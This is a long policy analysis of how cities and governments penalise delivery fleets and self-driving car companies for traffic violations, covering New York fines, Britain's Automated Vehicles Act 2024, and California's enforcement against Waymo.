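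That holds only if participants would have contested every ticket, which fleets outside the programme don't do. For "no standing" offences, where signs forbid drivers even to wait, those fleets disputed about half of their fines by value and got 18% off those, or about 9% off all of them. Participants got 21% off every such ticket. For double parking, the gap is much smaller, at about 32% against 36%. Some participants might have contested every ticket, though. Before the parcel company UPS joined, it paid an employee in Manhattan to do so and won half the time, according to The New York Sun's *Get a $115 Fine, Pay Only $98*. A company like that might pay less in fines outside the programme, though it would have to pay the employee.

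UPS's spokeswoman told the Sun that parking tickets were the "cost of doing business in New York". Rosenberg's *How Does the City Collect Parking Fines from Delivery Companies* reports that UPS paid $14.4 million for 254,868 tickets in the 2018 fiscal year, or about $57 each. The city then raised its fixed rates, and FreightWaves' *New York City hit UPS with $23M in parking fines in 2019* (2020) reports that the company paid around $23 million for 348,890 tickets in 2019, or about $66 each. The number of tickets rose by more than a third even though the average fine rose by a sixth. UPS may simply have delivered more parcels, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same vehicles, but there is no sign that paying $9 more per ticket persuaded its drivers to park elsewhere.

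Critics of the discount point to double parking, which made up 8.3% of participants' tickets in the 2024 fiscal year and 3.5% of other fleets' tickets, according to Streetsblog New York City. A consultant to trucking companies told the site that firms outside the program double-park less because they would have to prove in court that they were making a quick delivery. But the companies that join are those whose vans stop all day, so they would probably double-park more than other fleets whatever the fine.

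Participants in New York's discount programme still pay the full fine for 21 offences that matter more for safety, including blocking a bike lane and running a red light, though the red-light fine is only $50. State law also limits how much the city can charge, capping most parking fines at $50 and those for illegal stopping or standing at $100, before a $15 surcharge, according to reports.jehiah.cz's *NYC Parking Summonses & Repeat Violators*.

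The city's bus-mounted cameras offer a better model for fleets, because their fines for blocking a bus lane or bus stop rise with the number of tickets received in the previous 12 months. In the year to June 2025, the average bus-lane fine from these cameras was about $128 for vehicles with commercial plates and $69 for ordinary passenger cars, presumably because commercial vehicles were caught more often. Like penalty points, rising fines punish repeat offences more heavily, but they don't threaten anyone's licence. For a robotaxi company, the effect would depend on whether tickets were counted per car or across the whole fleet. If they were counted per car, each of the 577 different cars at 85 North Point Street could have received only a first-offence fine.

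### What research finds about fining companies

Studies of other corporate offences give little support to the idea that fines alone change a company's behaviour. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research up to 2012. Its combined analysis of ten studies of punitive sanctions found no statistically significant effect on offending by companies, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that assesses crime research.

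That is weaker evidence against fines than it sounds. The ten studies compared companies at one point in time. Since regulators tend to punish the worst offenders most, such studies can find heavy penalties and frequent offending together even if the penalties reduce offending. The penalties may also have been smaller than the gains from offending, in which case Becker's model would predict no effect.

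Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, followed this up with 80 estimates from 58 studies, comparing laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied between types of study. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the review for finding so many useful studies but thought that most of its tests had limits. The evidence is a little firmer for people who work in companies. Simon Goudie, who summarised the 2014 review for the research network that published it, reports that regulation has a small but consistent deterrent effect on their offending.

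None of these studies covered robotaxis. If their results carry over, a city might prevent more violations by asking Waymo every month what it has done about the ten addresses where it gets the most tickets than by adding $20 to each ticket. But Waymo says it is in regular contact with local agencies, and that contact did not prevent 577 tickets at one address. The questions may have little effect unless the inspector can also threaten a large penalty.

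### Reasons a fleet may respond anyway

A fleet is in some ways easier to deter than the same number of motorists, because its cars keep records and one repair fixes them all, while motorists each have to be persuaded to change their habits. In the example with 1,000 cars, spending £2 million prevents 10,000 breaches, or £200 for each.

Good records could also make parking fines work better. Suppose wardens catch one illegal stop in twenty. A $115 ticket then costs the company an average of $5.75 per illegal stop. If the cars reported every illegal stop and the city charged $5.75 for each, the company would pay the same total, but its software could compare the charge with the inconvenience of dropping the passenger round the corner. The fine would become a price for using the kerb. That may be reasonable for an empty coach bay, but not for a bike lane that cyclists are using.

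Growth gives the company a further reason to act. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. At the 2026 rate, its San Francisco parking fines come to nearly $0.9 million a year. If they grew in proportion to the fleet, they would reach about $4.3 million, and a repair that costs $2 million a year would save the company money, but by then the city would have five times as many illegal stops.

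Reputation may matter more to a company than any of these fines, but it is difficult to measure. After Waymo's cars added to holiday traffic jams in July 2026 and the mayor of San Francisco raised the matter with the state, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described the company as having "a bad couple of months in the press." The following month, state regulators approved a large expansion of its Bay Area service. The publicity may have cost Waymo customers or made its managers more careful, but it did not stop the company from growing.

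I doubt that concern for its reputation does much to deter Waymo from parking illegally. An illegal stop benefits the passenger, who gets out at the door, and delays people on buses and bicycles who may never have been Waymo's customers. Injuries are different because they frighten the passengers the company needs. Minor violations also have to become public before they can embarrass the company, and the San Francisco and Austin figures came out only because journalists obtained the cities' records.

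## How does Britain's Automated Vehicles Act penalise a self-driving company?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule, the Secretary of State for Transport will be able to order the company behind it to fix the fault, make the company compensate people the car held up, fine it, or stop its cars from driving themselves. These powers go well beyond those of a San Francisco parking warden, who can do little more than add about $115 to Waymo's monthly invoice when ticketing one of its cars. None of the British powers was in force by late July 2026, and ministers had not yet decided how large the fines could be.

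### Who answers for the car

Before a car may legally drive itself, the Secretary of State has to authorise it. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), the company responsible for how it drives. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which recommended the role in their joint report of 2022, expected the ASDE to be a vehicle manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The ASDE must make sure the car stays safe and legal for as long as people use it, and must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job.

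Some authorised cars will need a user-in-charge, someone in a position to take over the controls. Others, such as robotaxis, will carry only passengers or nobody. A licensed company, the no-user-in-charge operator, will oversee those journeys and respond to problems. One company can be both the ASDE and the operator, but if Wayve and Uber ran a fully driverless taxi service in London, Wayve might be the ASDE and Uber the operator.

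A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, so if it runs a red light, she gets no fine and no points. She loses this immunity if the car tells her to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, a car she has left parked illegally, or offences committed after she tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it shouldn't. She must also be fit to drive, because the law treats her as the driver for other purposes, so it would still be an offence for her to be drunk while the car drives itself.

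### An offence by an imaginary driver

The user-in-charge is immune and robotaxis have no driver, so section 44 of the Act defines breaches by the car itself. A car commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control.

This saves Parliament from writing separate rules for software, and any change to the rules for motorists also applies to self-driving cars. It also covers minor matters such as bus lanes and parking. FirstGroup, a bus company, told the Law Commissions that a car straying into a bus lane could delay up to 100 people, so the regulator ought to take such breaches seriously even when nobody is in danger.

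Some offences depend on what a driver knew or intended, which is hard to apply to software. Section 44 therefore assumes that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This means an offence that requires proof of intent can't be a traffic infraction, but running a red light can, and so can careless or dangerous driving, which courts judge mainly by the quality of the driving. The assumption probably also prevents the company from using defences that require a motorist to prove what she honestly believed.

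The company's level of care doesn't matter at this stage. If its car runs a red light, the car has committed an infraction even if the developer tested it for ten years, just as a careful motorist who misses the signal has committed an offence. But under the Act a car travels "legally" if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low, so Parliament evidently expected authorised cars to break the rules occasionally.

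### Orders, fines and suspensions

The mildest formal sanction is a compliance notice, under section 34. It requires the company to act by a set date to make similar infractions less likely. The regulator can state the result it wants and leave the method to the company, as developers had asked. Five AI, a British self-driving company, told the Law Commissions that a repair chosen by the regulator might break something else, and that better sensors might fix a fault that looked like a software problem. The Commissions accepted this for technical faults but thought the regulator could be more specific about what companies tell their customers, even down to the words and symbols they use.

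One notice can deal with many breaches. If the parking violations behind Waymo's 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street in San Francisco had happened in Britain, the regulator could have covered all of them in a single notice telling the authorised self-driving entity to stop its cars from waiting there. The 577 fines did not require Waymo to do that.

Redress notices, under section 35, are for people who have suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance on the road. Anyone injured will normally have a claim against the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, so the Law Commissions had more scattered harms in mind, such as delays to bus passengers when self-driving cars repeatedly misuse bus lanes. If nobody can trace the passengers, the money could go to a charity that represents them. The energy regulator Ofgem already does something similar, and after a power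 cut in August 2019 three energy companies agreed to pay £10.5 million into its redress fund. Since delayed bus passengers rarely claim, redress notices could fill a gap, though it will be difficult to decide how much money a thousand people's annoyance is worth.

Under section 36, the regulator can impose fines, which the Act calls monetary penalties. It can fine an ASDE if its car commits an infraction, and can fine an ASDE or an operator for breaking the conditions of its authorisation or licence, or for ignoring a notice. If the company keeps breaking a condition or ignoring a notice, the fine can grow by a set amount each day until it complies. A fine for an infraction can't grow this way.

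That difference fits Craswell's point about penalties that a company can be certain of avoiding. A company can always answer a notice, even though it can't guarantee that its cars will never run a red light, so the penalty for ignoring a notice can safely be very large. The Law Commissions wanted the most serious penalties for companies that failed to respond properly to a compliance order. Even after a company gives up its role, the regulator can penalise it for what happened while it held the role.

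The strongest sanctions are in section 8, which lets the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. A single traffic infraction is enough to justify any of these, even if the company doesn't agree. As written, this is far harsher than the treatment of motorists, who can run three red lights in three years and keep their licences. An authorisation can also cover every car of a type, so one decision could stop a whole fleet. The Commissions saw suspension and withdrawal as a last resort, for serious breaches and for companies that had ignored milder sanctions.

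The regulator's power to vary an authorisation is more useful for everyday faults. Each authorisation specifies the places and circumstances in which a car may drive itself. If a fleet misjudged dim signals after dark, the regulator could ban it from driving itself at night, or at particular junctions, until the company had repaired the software. Penalty points can't restrict a human driver this selectively, because a driver who reaches 12 loses the right to drive anywhere.

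Under sections 34 to 36, the regulator can't issue a notice to the ASDE over an infraction that the operator "wholly caused" by breaking its licensing rules. If an operator ignored a rule to clean the cameras and a car with a filthy lens ran a red light, the regulator would pursue the operator. But if the software should have noticed the dirty lens and stopped the car, the operator was only part of the cause, and the ASDE would be liable too. The exception doesn't apply to section 8, so the regulator could still suspend the car's authorisation whoever was to blame.

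The Act has no matching exception for anyone else's mistakes. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested to the Law Commissions that the regulator should be able to penalise other parties too, and gave the example of councils that have not made their traffic orders available in digital form. An ASDE whose car broke a speed limit that was missing from the map would still be responsible for the infraction, although the regulator might decide to take no action.

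### Why the Law Commissions chose not to prosecute

A motorist who runs a red light can be fined without anyone investigating why, but the Law Commissions thought the reason mattered a great deal when software did it. In their scheme, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), the company responsible for the car, "will not simply be given a £130 fine". The regulator has to discuss with the company how the breach happened before choosing a sanction. The Commissions thought even harmless infractions were worth investigating because they could be an early sign that something had gone wrong with a car.

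They also doubted that criminal courts were suited to the job. Prosecutions can be expensive and slow, and their outcome is uncertain. A regulator with a range of civil sanctions can respond more quickly and in proportion to the breach. The authorities could already order a company to recall dangerous products, but the Commissions thought this power too inflexible for the variety of problems that self-driving cars would cause. For instance, a user might not have installed an update, or a council might not have told anyone about a new speed limit.

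Much of this thinking comes from *Regulatory Justice*, a 2006 review by the British lawyer Richard Macrory of how regulators punish companies. Macrory argued that regulators should normally start with advice, and that companies listen to it because they could face a real penalty. Under his six principles, a penalty should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any financial gain from the breach, suit the particular offender, be in proportion to the offence and the harm, put right the harm where appropriate, and deter future breaches.

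The Act follows most of these closely. Compliance notices are meant to change behaviour, redress notices are meant to put right harm, and a choice of sanctions lets the regulator suit the penalty to the offender. The Act is less certain to remove the gain, because no section requires a fine to be larger than what the company saved. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, preventing red-light breaches would cost £2 million a year, and the breaches did £5 million of harm a year. If the regulator took 18 months to issue a compliance notice and imposed no fine, the company would have saved £3 million by waiting, while its cars did £7.5 million of harm. The regulator needs to impose fines as well as compliance notices if companies are to repair faults before being told to.

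Most respondents to the Commissions' consultations supported the approach. In the first consultation, 84 of the 101 who answered the question agreed that a regulator should handle breaches by self-driving cars. In the third, held in 2020 and 2021, 58 of 68 supported the full list of proposed sanctions, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). Only one respondent opposed the list, arguing that criminal sanctions would be more appropriate.

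The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also supported the list but had a serious reservation about restorative conferences. The Commissions had suggested that after a death, the company's managers might attend one of these meetings with the victim's family to talk about what went wrong. The Bar Council doubted that the public would accept managers who had cut corners to save money avoiding criminal liability and "merely meeting the deceased's relatives to discuss future improvements". The Act's list of sanctions does not include restorative conferences, but no civil sanction can fully answer the Bar Council's objection, because it is about blame.

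Others worried that rich companies would treat fines as a running cost. A representative of the National Police Chiefs' Council said fines should not let companies "buy themselves out of any wrongdoing", and wanted the regulator to combine them with other measures. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety body, said fines should be large enough to stop a company from paying and leaving the fault unfixed. UPS's experience in New York suggests they were right to worry, but under the Act a company that pays and carries on can face further penalties. Once a compliance notice is in place, each day of delay can increase what the company owes, and the regulator can still suspend the cars.

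### How large the fine could be

The Law Commissions left the maximum fine to the government, and the Act requires ministers to set one in regulations. In December 2025, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) asked companies and the public how to set it and described three models from other British laws. The Gas Act 1986 limits fines to 10% of a company's turnover. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 sets a fixed limit of £2 million for some breaches, and the Data Protection Act 2018 allows fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

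The choice would make a large difference to some companies. The table uses invented turnovers and, for the second model, a fixed limit of £20 million, which is within the range the department asked about.

| Company's yearly turnover | 10% of turnover | Fixed limit of £20m | £17.5m or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2m | £0.2m | £20m | £17.5m |
| £200m | £20m | £20m | £17.5m |
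| £20bn | £2bn | £20m | £800m |

A turnover cap alone works poorly for a company that puts cars on the road years before it earns much money. If a fatal collision costs other people £2 million, the first company in the table could be fined only a tenth of that. The Act allows ministers to reduce the problem by counting the turnover of connected businesses, such as a parent company. The department also has to choose between worldwide and British turnover. A foreign company with a small British fleet would have a very low cap if only its British sales counted.

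Under the harm-based formula, a fine should not depend on a company's turnover, because a car that runs a red light is equally dangerous whether its owner is a start-up or one of the world's richest companies. But a cap is only an upper limit, mainly meant to leave room for the fines the regulator would want to impose, so a high cap does little damage provided the regulator doesn't treat it as a target.

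The department asked whether a fixed limit should be up to £10 million, £10–15 million, £15–20 million, £20–25 million or higher. For the 1,000-car fleet, even £10 million would cover the £7.5 million of harm done during an 18-month delay. In the same example, a fleet of 10,000 cars with repairs costing £20 million a year would save £30 million over the 18 months and do £75 million of harm. No single fine below £25 million could take away that saving. The Act allows the regulator to combine breaches but doesn't require it to, so the regulator might avoid the problem by issuing several notices. A company would probably challenge that, so it would be simpler to set a high enough cap from the start.

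The daily additions will have a separate cap, which could also be a fixed sum or a share of turnover. This cap may matter more than the main one. If a company saves £55,000 a day by putting off a repair that costs £20 million a year, a daily addition of £10,000 would give it little reason to hurry.

Companies that carry passengers in self-driving vehicles will also need permits, and the department asked about a separate limit on fines for breaking permit conditions. The bands for these fines run from "up to £20,000" to more than £1 million, so the lowest is one five-hundredth of the lowest band for ASDEs. Permit conditions cover matters such as where a service may run and which vehicles it may use. If an operator ran 100 cars outside its permitted area and each earned £200 a day there, a £20,000 fine would equal one day's takings. The lowest band would deter such an operator only if the daily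 additions to the fine were substantial or the company believed it could lose its permit.

Industry has pressed for restraint. In the earlier consultation, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the carmakers' trade body, said that unlimited discretion could lead to disproportionate fines like those it saw in the United States, and discourage sensible risk-taking. One member of the public wanted to fine the software company 1% of its worldwide revenue. techUK, the technology trade body, chose none of the bands in its reply to the department, *Call for Evidence* (2026). It asked the government to follow other regulators and not to treat self-driving cars as a special case. It also considered it unwise to set "fixed and arbitrary figures" at an early stage, and wanted the regulator to concentrate on correcting problems.

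In the same reply, techUK also asked for enough certainty for companies to plan their investments. The two requests are hard to reconcile, because a published cap is one of the few ways a company could know the most it could lose. The department gave this as a reason for having a cap. Following other regulators wouldn't settle the matter either, since the three models come from other regulators and differ by hundreds of millions of pounds.

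Road-safety groups have said more about learning from infractions than about the size of fines. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety and the research organisation TRL told the Law Commissions that the regulator should sort and investigate infractions as carefully as collisions, and use the results to improve both the rules and the tests cars must pass. Other companies learn little from a fine unless somebody publishes the reason for it.

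### What is in force

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations to start it. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that on 1 January 2026 the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle began to cover self-driving equipment and its software. The passenger permit scheme followed on 15 May, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons dated 28 July 2026. Section 84, which allows fines and other civil sanctions for breaking permit rules, did not take effect with it, so the authorities can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit but cannot fine its holder under the Act.

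The rest will take longer. Nobody can authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, so there are no ASDEs to penalise yet. The consultation on a draft statement ran until 9 September 2026. The government had not responded to the evidence it collected on fines by the date of the Simmons & Simmons briefing, almost five months after the deadline for submissions.

### A red light, then a fatal crash

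Suppose the scheme is in force and a camera catches a driverless taxi running a red light at a London junction. The police first treat it like any other car and write to the registered keeper. The keeper replies that the car was driving itself, and the police pass the case to the regulator. The Law Commissions described this process using the example of a speed camera that catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone.

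A human driver would by now have been offered the usual £100 fixed penalty and three penalty points. The regulator instead asks the company what the car detected and why it didn't stop, and may give only advice if the fault is minor and new. The Department for Transport plans to try informal measures first and to consider the breach's severity and cause, whether it has happened before and the company's record. If the regulator decides to go further, it must first send a notice of intent, which can also warn the company that it may have to pay the regulator's costs. The company can appeal against the final decision.

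A motorist might understandably resent this, because she might also have found the signal hard to see, and no official will spend weeks discussing it with her. The department acknowledges the contrast, describing the approach to human drivers as "strict criminal enforcement of road traffic rules". But a compliance notice that made the company repair its whole fleet would probably cost it far more than £100.

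The regulator can only penalise a breach it knows about, and most junctions have no camera. The department expects companies to report their cars' infractions regularly, which could bring the chance of detection close to the 90% in the earlier examples. But it also asked how a company would know that its car had committed one. The Law Commissions had been doubtful about self-reporting, at least at first, because a car that misreads a sign usually behaves as programmed and may record nothing unusual. For faults like mistaking a dim red light for a green one, the regulator will still need cameras, police officers and complaints from cyclists, and the chance of detection may be nearer the 2% that applied to motorists.

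Suppose the same taxi turns right at the next junction and kills a pedestrian on the crossing. If a person had been driving, the police would investigate a possible crime, and the driver could face trial for causing death by careless or dangerous driving. If the car was driving itself, there would be no driver who could have committed either offence. The police would lose their usual grounds for searching the company's premises, so the Law Commissions recommended that the regulator should be able to get a warrant instead.

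The regulator can suspend the car's authorisation on suspicion of an infraction while it investigates, and Schedule 1 to the Act allows a faster procedure in urgent cases. All the company's cars of that type might be off the road within days. A human driver suspected of an offence may well keep driving until the case reaches court, although bail conditions or an interim ban can prevent it.

The regulator then considers whether a competent and careful person would have driven as the car did. If the pedestrian stepped out so suddenly that no such driver could have stopped, there was no infraction, just as a human driver would have committed no offence. If the car drove badly, the regulator can fine the company up to a maximum set by ministers, can order it to correct the software, and can withdraw its authorisation. The victim's family would claim compensation from the insurer. Nobody would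 be convicted of a driving offence or go to prison for the way the car was driven.

A separate team of inspectors may also investigate to help prevent another death, without blaming anyone. The regulator won't be able to demand the inspectors' evidence, so that companies can speak to them openly. Driverless Futures?, a British research project, objected in the consultation that no-blame investigations suit industries with established technology and strict rules, and that in a new industry with few rules they could look like "an endorsement of recklessness". Separating the two bodies partly meets this objection, because the regulator can still hold the company responsible. But the regulator will have to collect its own evidence from a company that now has good reason to be careful about what it says.

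The company could still face a criminal charge, though a different one from the driver's. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits an offence if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and its senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. The fine is unlimited, and the court can order the company to publicise its conviction. The civil sanctions sections of the Automated Vehicles Act do not rule out this charge. If a court has already convicted a company of hiding safety information, they prevent the regulator from fining it for the same conduct, but they contain no such rule for manslaughter.

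Corporate manslaughter would be difficult to prove. The court would look at how the company was managed, whereas in a dangerous driving case it looks at the driving. A prosecutor would have a strong case if senior managers had read a report that the cars were failing to detect pedestrians at night and had released the software anyway. But if the developer had tested the car thoroughly and the fault appeared only in an unusual combination of rain and headlights, it is hard to see a gross breach by anyone, however badly the car drove. Driving that would send a motorist to prison could therefore leave the company with a civil fine and a repair to make, but no conviction.

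### The same rule with a different penalty

The Act almost completely adopts the first meaning of equivalence when defining a breach. Section 44 uses an imaginary driver to make the company answerable for anything that would get a person into trouble, from bad parking to a fatal collision. But the Act rejects equal fines. The Law Commissions ruled out sending the company the motorist's fine, and the £10 million and £25 million penalty bands are far too high to have been derived from £100.

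The regulator's use of its discretion will determine whether company penalties have the same effect on behaviour as the motorist's. The Department for Transport has said that some infractions won't justify an investigation and that some investigations won't end in a sanction. Suppose the regulator hears about 90% of red-light breaches and fines the company for one in twenty of those. The chance of a fine is then 4.5%, so each fine would have to be about £11,100 to cover £500 of expected harm, compared with £556 if the regulator fined every breach it heard about. The likely caps are well above £11,100. But a regulator that sees each breach as a lesson may be reluctant to fine a company that much for an incident in which nobody was hurt. If it usually gives advice instead, the company has little financial reason to look for the next fault before the regulator does.

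Outsiders may also struggle to find out how often the regulator uses its powers. The insurer NFU Mutual asked the Law Commissions for a public online register of improvement notices. The Act requires a yearly report on how self-driving cars are performing and a public register of authorisations, which will show when the Secretary of State has varied, suspended or withdrawn one. But sections 34 to 37 contain no duty to publish compliance notices or fines.

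## How do California and other places penalise driverless cars?

American police are already stopping driverless cars that break traffic rules, while Britain is still preparing its penalties. In September 2025, officers looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over but had no driver to ticket. The police department joked online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", Newsday reported.

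According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, a San Bruno sergeant explained that California law also prevented a ticket, because it let officers cite only human drivers for moving violations such as illegal turns. Jalopnik thought this rule made sense for ordinary cars, because the driver gets the ticket even if someone else owns the car. Parking tickets go to the vehicle's registered owner, so San Francisco could send Waymo thousands of them. California could therefore fine the company for its cars' parking violations but not for their moving violations.

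### California's notices

In 2024, the state legislature responded by passing Assembly Bill 1777, which created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue one to the company that holds the car's permit. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants those permits, adopted the detailed rules in April 2026, and officers could start issuing notices on 1 July.

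California's 2026 regulations let police issue notices to driverless car companies for moving violations, but the notices carry no fine. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police would be able to "cite" companies, and local news reports called the notices traffic tickets. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for state legislators, found "no specified penalties" for a notice. It pointed out that a person who gets a ticket has to pay, and can lose their licence after enough tickets.

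At a traffic stop, the officer writes down the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate, confirms that the car was driving itself, and leaves the notice with the registration and insurance documents. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving put someone at risk. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV.

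After a traffic stop, the DMV may learn of the violation only from the company that committed it. According to the Assembly's paper, police don't have to send the DMV their own copy of the notice and have no obvious way to check whether the company did. But a company that hid a notice would be taking a large risk. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if a company fails to pass on a notice in time. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's advice that a reported breach should carry a smaller penalty than a concealed one.

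The DMV can follow up a notice by asking for video, sensor data, the software version, a list of similar incidents and an account of what the company has done about them. The DMV's regulation gives running a red light as an example of behaviour that can justify a shorter deadline for answering. In KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the DMV said repeated or severe violations may lead to "incremental enforcement actions", and eventually to the loss of the permit. But the regulation doesn't specify how many notices are too many, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with them.

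### Blocking emergency crews

California plans to fine companies if their robotaxis block police, firefighters or ambulance crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly's paper. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. In Austin, Texas, as many as five Waymos got in the way of police and emergency crews responding to a shooting, DeGeurin reported.

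The 30-minute threshold limits the fine's effect, whatever its size. A company whose car held up an ambulance for 25 minutes would not be fined, although the first few minutes matter most for a patient whose heart has stopped. A fine that began after two minutes and rose with each further minute would give the company a reason to hurry from the start.

Other rules cover some of the earlier delay. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. If its cars don't comply, the company can lose part or all of its permit.

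A company that employs enough people to move stranded cars can nearly always avoid blocking a fire engine for half an hour. By Craswell's reasoning about avoidable penalties, the state could set this fine well above the harm without making companies overcautious. Companies would mainly respond by keeping more staff on call, which the state wants.

### The freeway order

Until 2026, the only formal sanctions California's DMV could impose on a company that broke its rules were suspending or revoking its permit. It used them against only two companies in eight years, according to the Assembly's paper. One was Pony.ai, which lost its permit in 2021 after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The other was Cruise. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in 2023, the DMV thought a ban too drastic and instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

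The new rules let the DMV order that kind of reduction itself. It can limit a company's cars to certain areas, hours, road types or weather, reduce their number, or require a staff member in each car. Under section 228.22(c), it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

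In November 2026 the DMV restricted where Waymo could operate. On 5 November, three of the company's driverless cars drove into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A spokesman told the Associated Press that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). This is the test in section 228.22(c), which is probably the legal basis for the order.

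Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. A lawsuit would have had little basis, because there was no victim to compensate. The DMV could act on the danger alone, as Polinsky and Shavell suggest the law should when someone can judge how risky an act is.

The DMV could have gone further and stopped Waymo's whole California fleet, on city streets as well as freeways, while the company's November recall was open. The DMV may immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall of its driving software, and Waymo's recall covered all 4,488 of its cars. Using that power routinely would be unwise, because a company that expected to lose its fleet might delay declaring a recall.

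### What the order cost Waymo

The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel so it can work on a fix.

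The order included no fine, and its main cost to Waymo is lost fares. If Waymo loses one ride in twenty because the journey takes too long without the freeway, and each would have brought in $25, it would lose about $625,000 a week. In less than two weeks, that would exceed its San Francisco parking fines, which came to nearly $1 million. If it loses only one ride in a hundred, that would take about eight weeks. Both shares are guesses, but they suggest that even a partial ban can cost a company far more than a large number of tickets.

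The order also affects passengers, some of whom will travel by freeway with a human driver instead. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. An average over all roads also can't show how the cars behave around people repairing a closed freeway, which was the DMV's concern.

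Waymo had already suspended its freeway rides once in 2026, on 19 May, and recalled about 4,000 cars. Federal records show 13 incidents in which its cars had entered closed construction areas on highways, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that rides began to return in late July. By November, cars were driving into construction zones again, despite what the DMV called "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

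A freeway ban keeps cars out of freeway construction zones while it lasts, but whether they stay out afterwards depends on the repair and how carefully the regulator checks it. The regulation requires the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied with the company's data on its fix. Here, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has set no date for a decision. Freeway rides were still suspended on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

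### Sending the ticket to the company

Texas and Arizona dealt with the San Bruno problem earlier and more simply, by deciding who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. In Arizona, a 2018 executive order allowed police to cite the company testing or operating a driverless car, and the legislature passed a similar law in 2021. Like Britain's imaginary driver, this approach makes the company answerable for ordinary traffic offences, but the company faces the same fine as an ordinary driver.

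In Texas, that fine is usually no more than $200 (about £150) plus court costs. That is less than the £222 at which the earlier company with 1,000 cars would have repaired its software, assuming 90% of breaches were fined. The real proportion in Texas is likely to be far lower, because the state banned most red-light cameras in 2019. A police officer usually has to see the offence, so the motorist who filmed the Waymo in Dallas couldn't have it ticketed on the strength of the video alone.

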